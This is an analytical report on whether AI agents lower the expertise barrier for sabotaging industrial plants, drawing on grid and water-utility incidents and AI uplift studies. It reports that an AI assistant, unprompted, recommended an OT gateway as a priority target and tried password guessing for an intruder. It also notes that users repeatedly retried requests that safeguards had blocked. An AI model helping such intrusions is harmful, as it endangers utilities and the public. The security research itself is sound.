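Technical analysts disagreed about which hackers were involved. CERT Polska matched the attackers' servers and routers to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which had not been publicly linked to a destructive attack. Dragos named Electrum, the group it blames for the 2016 blackout in Kyiv, with medium confidence, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid*. The disagreement affects any judgement about the attackers' expertise, because Electrum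 has built grid malware before. If Dragos is right, the attackers probably could have attempted something more ambitious.

### Exposed controllers in the United States, 2026

In a campaign that began in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 industrial devices. Since at least March 2026, a broader campaign has disrupted controllers in the US local government, water and energy sectors. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies, attributes this later campaign to an Iranian-affiliated group.

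The attackers connected directly to PLCs that their owners had left reachable from the internet, using the manufacturers' own programming software. They took the shortcut that Assante and Lee described, so they didn't need to cross an office network or write malware.

The attackers still carried out the later stages. They copied the files that hold a controller's program, then altered or deleted parts of the logic and changed the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the altered program preserved the plant's normal functions but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. This required payload engineering and concealment of a kind not seen at the Polish wind farms. The agencies report that a few of the incidents disrupted operations and caused financial loss.

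The attackers prepared for a long time, but most of that work wasn't for any one victim. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which identifies the group as CyberAv3ngers. Unit 42 traces 18 months of work, from January 2025 to July 2026, on rented servers equipped to communicate with several makes of controller. The disruptions had begun by March 2026, so the group needed at most about 14 of those months to prepare for them. It could also reuse the servers against one target after another, so the figure isn't comparable with the months Sandworm spent inside a single power company.

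A cruder wave of attacks hit water utilities at the end of July. Attackers targeted over 30 water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, according to Stengle and Tucker (2026) of the Associated Press. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, records that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July. CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems targeted that month, according to Kovacs (2026) of the trade site SecurityWeek.

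In most of the reported cases, the attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so the utilities could no longer monitor or control their equipment. At least one organisation also found altered programs. There is little sign that the attackers designed payloads for specific industrial processes, and they did not conceal the attacks from operators, who lost their view of the equipment at once. It is unclear how long the attackers prepared for this wave, but Musheno (2026) judges in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* that the attacks took months to prepare.

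The consequences varied widely. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an email describing boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. In the small city of Braham, Minnesota, staff noticed that the well feeding the water tower was malfunctioning, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody there lost water, because the tower usually holds two days' supply.

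Unlike the wider campaign, the July attacks have not been officially attributed. The FBI and EPA named no country. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after our water now* describes a leaked memo that relayed a state-level assessment linking the Minnesota intrusions to Iranian-affiliated hackers, and notes that no US agency had formally attributed them at that point. Musheno and others call the attacks Iranian. The timing and targets make that plausible, but it remains a suspicion.

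### Did these attackers get round the expertise barrier?

These cases may show that attackers already manage without rare expertise, in which case AI would mainly let them attack more sites, faster and with fewer people. The July water attacks support this best. The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout concluded attackers could produce the publicly described effects without exploiting any software flaw. The 4,407 Rockwell controllers found exposed worldwide are not all victims, but the count suggests that many targets remain.

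The attack on Polish wind and solar farms also needed fewer stages, since default passwords and simple sabotage were enough to cut off 30 sites in a day. The Lviv attack is a fairly good example too. The attackers needed some custom software, but nobody has shown that they needed deep knowledge of how a heating system works.

Attacking many sites quickly does not obviously require AI. The Polish attackers automated part of their work, and nothing in CERT Polska's account suggests that they needed more than ordinary scripts. Such scripts work well when every site has the same equipment with the same password. An AI agent would add more where sites differ, or where a step fails and somebody has to work out why. If this is right, it is useful to know how well an agent handles unfamiliar equipment and its own mistakes, as well as how fast it works.

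The other reading is that these attacks had limited effects *because* the attackers lacked the expertise. The July attacks also support this reading. The FBI and EPA found that the impact depended on what each controller did, what equipment it was, and whether staff could take over by hand. Similar tampering could flood one site and only inconvenience another, so the attackers were probably not choosing the result. At the Polish wind farms, attackers who may have been able to interrupt generation only cut communications. At the large heat and power plant, attackers had access for months and then tried to erase computers. These cases fit Krotofil and Larsen's distinction between breaking into a system and breaking it.

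But a small effect is poor evidence that attackers lack skill. Sandworm's 2022 attack was narrower than the earlier Ukrainian blackouts, each of which had combined several kinds of disruption, but few people would conclude that the group had lost the ability to do more. Proska and colleagues attribute the change to the pace of wartime operations and think that simpler tools saved the group time and resources. Attackers may also only want to be noticed. Slowik told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran's actions reflect a wish to say "we can hit you too". Defenders also helped limit the damage with backups, manual controls and the security software that stopped the Polish wiper.

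More elaborate engineering did not reliably produce longer outages. Industroyer's blackout in Kyiv lasted an hour, while Dragos reports that the much simpler FrostyGoop left people in Lviv without heat for two days. Those durations depended partly on how quickly staff could restore service, which has little to do with the attackers' expertise.

The two readings conflict less if we consider the attacker's goal. The later cases favour the first reading when the goal is to interrupt a service. Attackers have done this repeatedly with stolen or default passwords and the victim's own software, and an AI agent wouldn't need to understand the industrial process to help them. The second reading is more plausible when the goal is to wreck machinery or cause a chosen kind of harm. Public accounts of the later attacks describe many disabled controllers and communications devices, but no destroyed turbine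 or pump. This is only weak support for the second reading, because there is no good evidence that most of these attackers were trying to destroy such equipment.

The altered controller programs of 2026 are the hardest to classify. Someone in that campaign could read a plant's control logic well enough to remove its alarms and shutdowns while leaving the rest working. This might count as another way around the barrier, because controller programming is an ordinary industrial trade, far more common than knowledge of uranium centrifuges. Removing a protection is also easier than predicting what the process will do without it, and nothing the agencies have published shows whether the attackers could predict that.

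## Rare expertise, and what it means to automate it

People who want to sabotage a plant but can't may lack knowledge, practised skill, time, or access to equipment and private documents. People tend to call all four "expertise", but an AI model that makes up for one may not help with the others.

*Knowledge* means facts and principles, such as how a refrigeration cycle works or how a particular brand of controller stores its program. Much of it is in textbooks, manuals and published standards, and language models have learned from a lot of that text. *Practised skill* is the ability to use knowledge when something unexpected happens. An experienced controls engineer who sees an odd reading can often tell whether the sensor, the wiring or the program is at fault, but might struggle to write down how.

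*Time* includes hours of work and time spent waiting, perhaps for equipment to arrive or for someone to open an email. *Access* means having equipment to test on and documents about the particular plant. A textbook on pumps won't show how one utility wired the pump at one of its forty tanks. Stuxnet's makers needed all four, and their access was the most unusual, since they apparently had the plant's design documents and, if Langner is right, working centrifuges. Triton's developers presumably needed at least a safety controller of the right make.

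### Assisting, replacing and enabling

AI can help an attacker in several ways. It can *assist an expert* who could do the job anyway. It can *replace an expert* by doing one specialist's part for a team that has the other skills. Or it can *enable a novice*, who could do none of the work alone.

Assisting an expert demands the least of the AI, because the expert will catch many of its mistakes. A team that uses AI in place of a specialist has to rely on work it can't fully judge, though it may be able to test the result. A novice can neither judge the work nor test it, so the AI has to get everything right or detect its own errors.

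| What is lacking | Assisting an expert | Replacing an expert | Enabling a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Fills gaps outside the expert's own field | Possible where the knowledge is published | Possible where it is published, but the novice can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one |
| Practised skill | Little needed | Only if the AI can recover from surprises | Only if the AI can recover from surprises, with nobody there to check it |
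| Time | Probably the main benefit | Saves working time but not waiting time | Saves working time, some of which goes on mistakes nobody recognises |
| Equipment and plant documents | Indirect help: stealing documents, reading them quickly, simulating equipment | The same indirect help | The same indirect help, if the novice can use the results |

The last row is the hardest for AI to change, because a model can't reproduce a wiring diagram it was never given. It may help someone steal the diagram, but that still requires breaking in.

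Even in ordinary hacking, it isn't settled who gains most from AI. In NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 capture-the-flag challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one challenge, and that the AI teams' advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. By contrast, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones in the same contest. The two accounts may rest on different measures. Teams also entered in one category or the other, so the two groups may have differed in skill to begin with.

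Anthropic studied malicious users of its own models and found that the most sophisticated attackers are no longer the only ones who can work across every stage of an intrusion. This is some evidence that AI is widening what less skilled people attempt. It is weaker evidence about what they achieve, because Anthropic sees what people ask its models, but much less of what happens afterwards on a victim's network.

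### Is knowledge of the machinery the scarce part?

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the security company's industrial team, brings AI into Krotofil and Larsen's argument that access alone isn't enough to break a plant. The review says attempts to attack industrial equipment are becoming more frequent, but many look "timid, lazy, or clumsy". It contrasts these with fast16, sabotage malware from 2005 that researchers uncovered only recently. Fast16 quietly falsified the results of software that engineers used to model explosions, and its makers evidently understood the physics of nuclear weapons.

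The reviewers then forecast that AI will soon close the skill gap between today's many careless attackers and the few expert ones of the past. They reason that industrial companies use AI models for a growing range of OT tasks, so the models accumulate knowledge of industrial processes that attackers will one day exploit. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, a Help Net Security article about the review, calls knowledge of the machinery "the scarce ingredient".

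Much of the argument relies on two Israeli cases from the review. In one, attackers tampered with a food producer's refrigeration controllers, which destroyed the compressors and released refrigerant into the atmosphere. Engineers could not get identical replacements, so they reworked much of the system, which took most of a week. The security firm Profero, which responded to the incident, attributes it to Cyber Isnaad Front, a persona it says the Iranian state directs. In the other case, the attackers erased a controller's configuration, and recovery took several days.

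The damage at the food plant goes further than anything reported from the Polish or American attacks, where controllers stopped working but machinery survived. Kaspersky ICS CERT infers from it that the attackers understood refrigeration systems and their safety weaknesses surprisingly well. This is a fair inference, though we can't tell from the damage alone how much of it they planned. Refrigeration engineering is also an ordinary trade, taught in colleges and documented in manuals. Any shortage of this expertise is among people who attack plants, and a language model trained on such material might help fill it.

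The other case is ZionSiphon, malware whose author apparently wanted to sabotage Israeli desalination and water treatment plants. It never had its intended effect. The security company Darktrace wrote in April 2026 that it could have done significant damage if it had worked, but specialists in industrial security disagreed. In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, the analyst Jimmy Wylie calls it a poor attempt to generate OT malware with a language model, and finds little or no knowledge of desalination in it. The names it used to recognise a desalination plant were fictional, and a language model probably generated them.

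Wylie adds that correcting the error Darktrace had found would not have made the malware work. He estimates that a working version would take months of research and probably an intrusion into the victim's network to collect information. CyberScoop's *Dragos*, a news article on the dispute, reports that Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known malware samples capable of threatening industrial control systems and doesn't include this one.

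The ZionSiphon malware may never have been a serious weapon. *ZionSiphon*, by Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, judges it more likely to be a mock-up or a proof of concept that doesn't work. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* describes the design as coherent and deliberate, but finds no sign that the developer could have communicated properly with any particular make of controller. It also raises the possibility that the malware was partly psychological warfare.

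If ZionSiphon was a sincere attempt, it is a good example of AI failing to enable a novice. The model seems to have invented plausible details, and the author couldn't tell. But nobody has established which model the author used or how. Analysts who look for signs of AI use will also find the failures more easily than the successes, because competent malware written with AI might leave no such obvious traces.

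The attack that wrecked the food plant's compressors and the ZionSiphon malware, which did nothing, differ in access and programming skill as well as in knowledge of machinery. The food plant's attackers had reached a real site's controllers, whereas nothing shows that ZionSiphon's author had ever been inside a water plant's network. ZionSiphon's author was also weak at ordinary malware writing, since Dragos found faults in the parts that had nothing to do with water. Comparing the two cases therefore can't show which factor mattered most, and Help Net Security goes too far in arguing that domain knowledge explains the whole difference in outcome.

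The forecast about AI has less evidence behind it. Kaspersky's review cites an intrusion in Mexico in which a model pointed the attackers to a connection between the office network and the industrial one, and suggested a way in that failed. Recognising such a connection takes knowledge of industrial networks but not of pumps or compressors, so the case shows AI supplying network expertise without testing whether it can supply process expertise. The review also asserts, without testing it, that models pick up process knowledge from the companies that use them. That source may not be necessary, given how much engineering knowledge is already published.

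### Two earlier attempts to find the costly stages

In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (2020), Dakota Cary and Daniel Cebul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how machine learning might change cyberattacks meant to cause physical damage. They studied the malware from past attacks, reviewed the research on machine learning and industrial systems, and considered which parts of an attack each technique could make easier. They concluded that machine learning "will make the good attackers better" without improving the less sophisticated ones.

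*Process comprehension* is the industry's term for a nearly complete understanding of how a particular plant works. Two factories that make the same product may have different control systems because their layouts, suppliers and local regulations differ, so an attack that works at one site may fail at another.

The most relevant experiment they describe took place on a water treatment testbed, a small working plant built for research. Researchers trained two machine-learning models of the process using only past readings from the plant's historian, the database that logs its operating data. An algorithm then searched the models for combinations of settings that would make a tank overflow. It found 27, and further tests showed that attacks found this way also worked on the real testbed. The method partly replaced both a process engineer and a plant to rehearse on. But the testbed had no separate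 mechanical protections that might have stopped the overflow, and hackers can't reach such devices because they aren't connected to any network.

Cary and Cebul thought that only states already able to attack industrial systems could use such a method. Attackers would still have to steal the historian's data, write software for obscure industrial protocols and place it correctly in the network, and they would also need machine-learning skills. Part of this reasoning is out of date, because an attacker in 2020 would have had to train a specialised model, whereas anyone can now instruct a code-writing agent in English. But attackers still need the plant's own data, and the mechanical protections are still there.

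Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of advanced AI is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. They propose tracking the cost of carrying out a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

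They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven kinds of attack to study, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown software flaws. To find the *bottlenecks*, the stages that are hardest for attackers, they used records of real intrusions from Google's security firm Mandiant and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. They admit that these estimates are subjective. Finally, they chose 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks, so that a model's results could indicate which costs it might reduce.

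The paper reports results for only one model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50. That score is now out of date, but the paper's distinction between two kinds of uplift remains more useful. *Capability uplift* lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, and *throughput uplift* lets attackers work faster or at a larger scale. An AI provides mostly throughput uplift when it assists an expert, and capability uplift when it enables a novice.

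The seven attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues chose aren't well suited to studying industrial attacks. They gave priority to common types of attack, and sabotage of plants is rare, so none of the seven reaches a physical process. Stuxnet appears as an example of an attack using previously unknown software flaws. Those flaws mattered, but a test built around them would miss the centrifuge engineering, which was much harder to come by. The method could still be useful for OT if someone applied it to industrial cases and asked process engineers, as well as hackers, what each stage would cost.

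### RAND's trial with novices

The best way to find out whether AI enables novices is to compare novices who are given it with novices who are not. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, conducted at the research organisation RAND for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted hacking challenges arranged in three chains, each resembling an attack from start to finish. A randomly chosen half of them received AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

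AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder ones with or without it, and most of the estimated gains were statistically insignificant, so chance could explain them. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The trial had 157 people spread across skill levels and two arms, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

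The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave novices some basic skills or the motivation to carry on, but didn't improve their work equally throughout. Safeguards also blocked at least one request from half the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up attempts.

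The result was out of date a month after the trial appeared. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026), by members of the same team, reports a re-test of the challenges with Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself instead of advising a person. Using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

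So the people in the trial may have limited what the AI could achieve. A chatbot's user has to understand the advice, carry it out and report what happened, and a novice can make mistakes at any of these steps. An agent does all of that itself. The RAND team first tested whether AI could enable a novice through conversation, and then whether it could replace the hacker.

The re-test was not a second trial, because the people typing the prompts were researchers who had designed the challenges, and no group of novices worked without the agent for comparison. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had left on a target, so at least one attempt didn't start from a clean system. Nobody was defending the targets, and the researchers say that tests now need active defenders because the models have become too capable for passive tests. Even so, the increase from almost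 no completions to all of them is too large for these limitations to explain.

### From office networks to plants

RAND's challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. None involved a physical process. The skills they tested are useful in the early part of most industrial attacks, and the intruders in the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 used fairly ordinary skills of this kind to get in. RAND's results therefore probably apply to that part of an attack on OT, at least where attackers enter the plant through Windows computers and stolen passwords.

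An AI agent's performance on office networks is a poor guide to its performance on industrial ones. Most office networks run similar software, and that software and its flaws are well documented, so a model's training data includes many examples of nearly every problem. Cary and Cebul describe industrial networks as mixtures of machines from many vendors, often using obscure or proprietary protocols and arranged differently at every site. The training data may include little about the equipment and nothing about the particular site.

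Feedback is also slower and less certain in a running plant. A solver in a capture-the-flag task either finds the flag or doesn't, and can usually try again in seconds. Someone experimenting on a plant may have to wait hours for a tank to fill, may not know whether a reading is accurate, and can alert the staff with one mistake. An agent that succeeds by trying many things quickly loses much of its advantage there. The spying malware Havex was reportedly discovered in 2014 after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown at one plant, according to Cary and Cebul, even though its operators were only gathering information.

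UK AISI tests models separately on a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial control system. A model that scores well on the first won't necessarily score well on the second.

### The slow stage and the missing specialist

Hackers and engineers may therefore get very different amounts of help from the same AI. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that some stages delay a whole campaign more than others.

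Suppose that an attack takes 12 weeks of reconnaissance, 8 of exploitation, 16 of payload engineering and 4 of work on concealment, one after another. These numbers are invented, because none of the documented attacks supports real ones. The total is 40 weeks. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster and leaves the others alone, the new total is

12/10 + 8/10 + 16 + 4 = 22 weeks.

Speeding up half the work tenfold has made the attack less than twice as fast. Better AI for the same two stages would hardly help, because 20 weeks would remain even if those stages took no time. But halving the time spent on payload engineering would cut the total from 22 weeks to 14. Computer designers call this pattern Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

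AI would speed up the attackers more if they could reuse their payload. At a second site with identical equipment, they would skip the 16 weeks of engineering and repeat only the other stages, which would take 24 weeks without AI and 6 with it, so the same AI would make them four times faster. An agent that knows nothing about machinery could do the most harm in this situation, which resembles the recent attacks on many similar, poorly protected sites. Cary and Cebul consider the differences between plants a natural barrier to such copying, but an incomplete one, because ten companies held about two thirds of the world market for factory automation in 2019.

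Time is the more forgiving shortage, because a patient group can wait out a slow stage. A missing skill can stop an attack altogether. Imagine that a particular kind of damage requires a network intruder, a controller programmer, an expert on the plant's safety system and a process engineer who can predict how the machinery will respond. An AI replaces the first three perfectly. The group can now enter the network, rewrite the controllers' programs and understand the protections, but nobody can say which change would produce the damage it wants. Stage times add up, whereas the chances of success at each necessary task multiply:

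1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

In practice the last number would rarely be zero, because the group could guess or ask the AI to guess. If the guess were right one time in twenty, the whole attack would succeed at most one time in twenty, however good the AI was at everything else. A wrong guess might also shut the plant down and expose the intruders, as happened to the attackers who used Triton. A group content with any disruption wouldn't need the process engineer.

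Replacing three of the four specialists still makes the attack easier to organise, because the group has to recruit only one person and fewer people could reveal the plan. Which specialists a group lacks also depends on who starts the attack. A gang of hackers needs an engineer, but an engineer with a grudge against a former employer may already know the process, the safety system and the controllers, and need only a hacker. Of the four specialists, today's agents come closest to replacing the hacker.

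## Reconnaissance of the network and the plant

Reconnaissance requires hacking skills at first and engineering knowledge later. An intruder in a water company's office network has to find out which computers are there and recognise any that collect readings from the pumping stations. Even then, the intruder doesn't know how the town's water supply behaves when a pump stops.

### Three kinds of reconnaissance

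*Mapping a network* means listing its computers, the services they run, the accounts that can log in to them and the connections between them. The work is much the same at a bank as at a water plant, and it gives quick feedback because a computer either responds to a probe or doesn't.

*Recognising industrial equipment* means identifying which machines on that map belong to the plant or lead to it. One example is an industrial gateway, a server that passes data between the control network and the office. Recognising such machines takes some knowledge of industrial products, but manufacturers publish much of it in their manuals.

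*Understanding the physical process* means knowing what the equipment does to the water, gas or electricity, and what would happen if it did something else. This is the process comprehension that Cary and Cebul describe. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi note in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* that people have called attacking these systems "both easy and impossible". Either can be accurate, depending on whether the attacker would accept any disruption or wants a particular kind of damage.

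The long reconnaissance before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine seems to have been mostly mapping and recognition. Some attackers now seem to want more than a list of devices. Dragos says a group it calls Kamacite systematically mapped control loops across US infrastructure throughout 2025, according to Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026). Someone who has mapped a control loop knows roughly what each device in it is for, but not necessarily how the process will respond.

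### What a textbook leaves out

A language model can explain how a tank, a pump and a level sensor work together, because many textbooks explain this. To predict what will happen at a particular tank, the model also needs the site's drawings and settings, and some idea of how the staff run the site.

Engineers record the layout of a plant in piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how the pipes, valves, pumps and sensors connect. The diagram for the tank would show whether there is a second pump and whether staff can bypass the tank. The settings include the target level, the alarm limits and any delay before the pump starts, and engineers adjust them over the years. Operating habits may not be written down. Operators might let the level fall every evening and refill the tank at night, when electricity is cheaper, and an outsider could easily mistake that routine drop for the start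 of an emergency. Operators might also have learned to ignore a faulty alarm.

Each of these sources is hard to use without the others. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, notes that the same pump command may have a readable name on one controller and only a number on another. An attacker who has the numbers still needs a document that connects them to the pump. Drawings also go out of date and may never have shown improvised changes like the protection system at Natanz.

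Attackers sometimes don't need to know the particular plant. On 11 and 12 October 2026, someone changed settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France, causing fires, equipment damage and food losses, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Refrigeration probably varies much less between shops than piping does between chemical plants, so what an attacker learns about one shop may apply to hundreds. Old readings can also make up for missing drawings, as in the water testbed experiment that Cary and Cebul describe.

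### The Monterrey intrusion

The best public evidence of AI doing reconnaissance near a real plant comes from an intrusion in Mexico that Kaspersky's reviewers cited in their forecast. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies, according to the security company Gambit Security. Dragos counted 11 government bodies and a water utility. Gambit recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility, which provides water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area.

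Dragos analysed more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written, and published its findings in May 2026. The evidence is unusually good for a case of this kind. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts it with an earlier espionage campaign that used Claude, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 without the technical traces outsiders needed to check its account. Independent researchers disputed that account.

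According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and refine the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the data and produce reports in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote had 17,000 lines of code and relied on publicly known techniques. Dragos thinks AI cut tool development from days or weeks to hours.

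The intruder used Claude to explore the office network, where it found a server running an industrial gateway, along with software for monitoring and controlling the utility's equipment. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the intruder had not asked it to look for OT. Claude still identified the gateway, rated it as valuable because of its importance to national infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. All this happened within hours of the intruder entering the network.

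Claude then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guessing. Both failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached any control system or seen any of the utility's industrial operations. Claude had mapped a network and recognised a piece of industrial equipment on it, but had learned nothing about the water process.

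### How much Monterrey shows

Dragos says in its analysis of the case that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities", and that its investigations have not found attackers using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. But the page introducing its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, says: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." The two statements are compatible if "novel" means new to specialists. The intruder learned nothing from Claude that an industrial security consultant wouldn't have known, but apparently had no such consultant.

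Probably the best argument for taking the case seriously, made on the same page, is that far more intruders attack office networks than attack OT, so the number attacking OT could grow a lot if even a small share of the others followed an AI's suggestion to target it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for the water companies that belong to this information-sharing body, similarly says that attacks using AI are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but that AI makes common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit and increases the number of people who can target OT.

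In the Monterrey attack, the intruder failed to get into the only industrial system they are known to have tried, and trying to guess its password took no knowledge of pumps or water treatment. The evidence therefore doesn't support the broader claim by Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, who told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge".

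Help Net Security calls the attack worthless but the "pointing" valuable. It argues that a model able to recognise a gateway supplies the expertise whose scarcity has kept attacks on machinery rare. Earlier in the article, however, that expertise is refrigeration engineering, which is a different skill from recognising a gateway.

It is also hard to tell what difference the AI made. A human intruder who came across the gateway could have looked the product up in a few minutes. The AI mattered more if the intruder would otherwise have overlooked the gateway, but the recovered files don't show whether they would have. Dragos infers that the intruder knew little about OT because they showed no sign of such knowledge, which is reasonable but not conclusive. The intrusion took place in early 2026 and AI models have improved a good deal since, so the case probably understates what current ones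 can do. Dragos also has a commercial interest because it sells the kind of OT monitoring that its analysis recommends.

Attackers who already specialise in OT are adopting AI too. According to IntelFusions, researchers at the security company Recorded Future found that CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 attacks on industrial devices, now runs AI tools on its own infrastructure. These attackers can already recognise a PLC, so they presumably want help with other tasks.

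### Tests of mapping and recognition

Controlled tests can show how often an agent would miss a gateway or mistake a harmless server for one, which a single intrusion can't. They leave little doubt that agents can find their way around ordinary networks. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, lists reconnaissance as the first of seven stages in an attack and reports that a leading model completed an entire attack on a real network without human help. The last stage is normally control of an organisation's office network, not a plant. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers the institute's two simulated networks, each of which an agent has to explore to get through.

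In October 2026, Booz Allen reported a test of AI models in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. The systems were unfamiliar to them, so they must have done some mapping and recognition on the way. They also moved physical equipment, but an agent can do that without knowing how the movement would affect a working plant.

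*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested recognition more directly, with 81 tasks about digital substations, where the devices that control and protect the grid communicate over a network. In 30 tasks, the agent read the standard files that engineers use to describe a substation's devices and layout. Another 30 used recordings of network traffic, and the remaining 21 used a live simulated device.

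The better models scored close to 100% on inventory questions, such as how many devices a substation had or what voltages it used. Using only general-purpose tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 95.7% of the configuration-file tasks and 85.0% of the traffic tasks right. Agents did worse when they had to trace one device across recordings from different parts of the network, and the smaller models often lost track of it. Agents could usually find out what data the live device held and read its measurements. Newer models would probably do better on all of these tasks.

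These results are good evidence that models can recognise industrial equipment, at least where its documentation follows a published standard. The files also resemble plant drawings, since they record a substation's layout. But the researchers gave the agents the files, so the agents didn't have to find or steal them, and the questions were mostly about facts in the files. Counting a substation's breakers is much easier than predicting what the grid would do if one opened.

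### Frenos's test of attack planning

The security company Frenos tested AI models on the next step, planning an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems, new research shows*, an article for the news site Axios, reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models. In 2,520 of them, Frenos gave the model information about potential targets and asked it for a complete plan of the steps towards a particular objective.

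| Models, as Sabin groups them | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three of the ten | roughly 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The grouping of the models is confusing. Sabin writes that top-tier frontier models are dangerously good at planning attacks, yet the three models described as being at the frontier failed more than two thirds of the time, and a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did better than any of them. The most likely explanation is that these are two separate groups, and that the three best models belong to a newer or more capable tier. This is a guess, and it can't be checked against the models themselves because Frenos did not name them. Axios's figures are best read as a sign of how widely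 models differ. Each model made about 250 planning attempts on average, so luck is very unlikely to explain a gap between 5% and 90%.

The models wrote plans but did not carry them out, so a plan could count as a success and still fail in practice because of a wrong assumption about the plant. The models also started with information that a real attacker would have to collect. Frenos therefore tested how well they could use the results of reconnaissance, not whether they could do the reconnaissance themselves.

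Frenos also has a commercial interest in the results. A company announcement published by CIO Influence describes its AI agent and its analysis of the paths an attacker could take through an OT network. Customers are more likely to want that service if AI makes attacks easy to plan. The results could still be right, and the test may even have understated what the models could do. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the company used a fairly simple harness and that a more capable one could have improved the scores.

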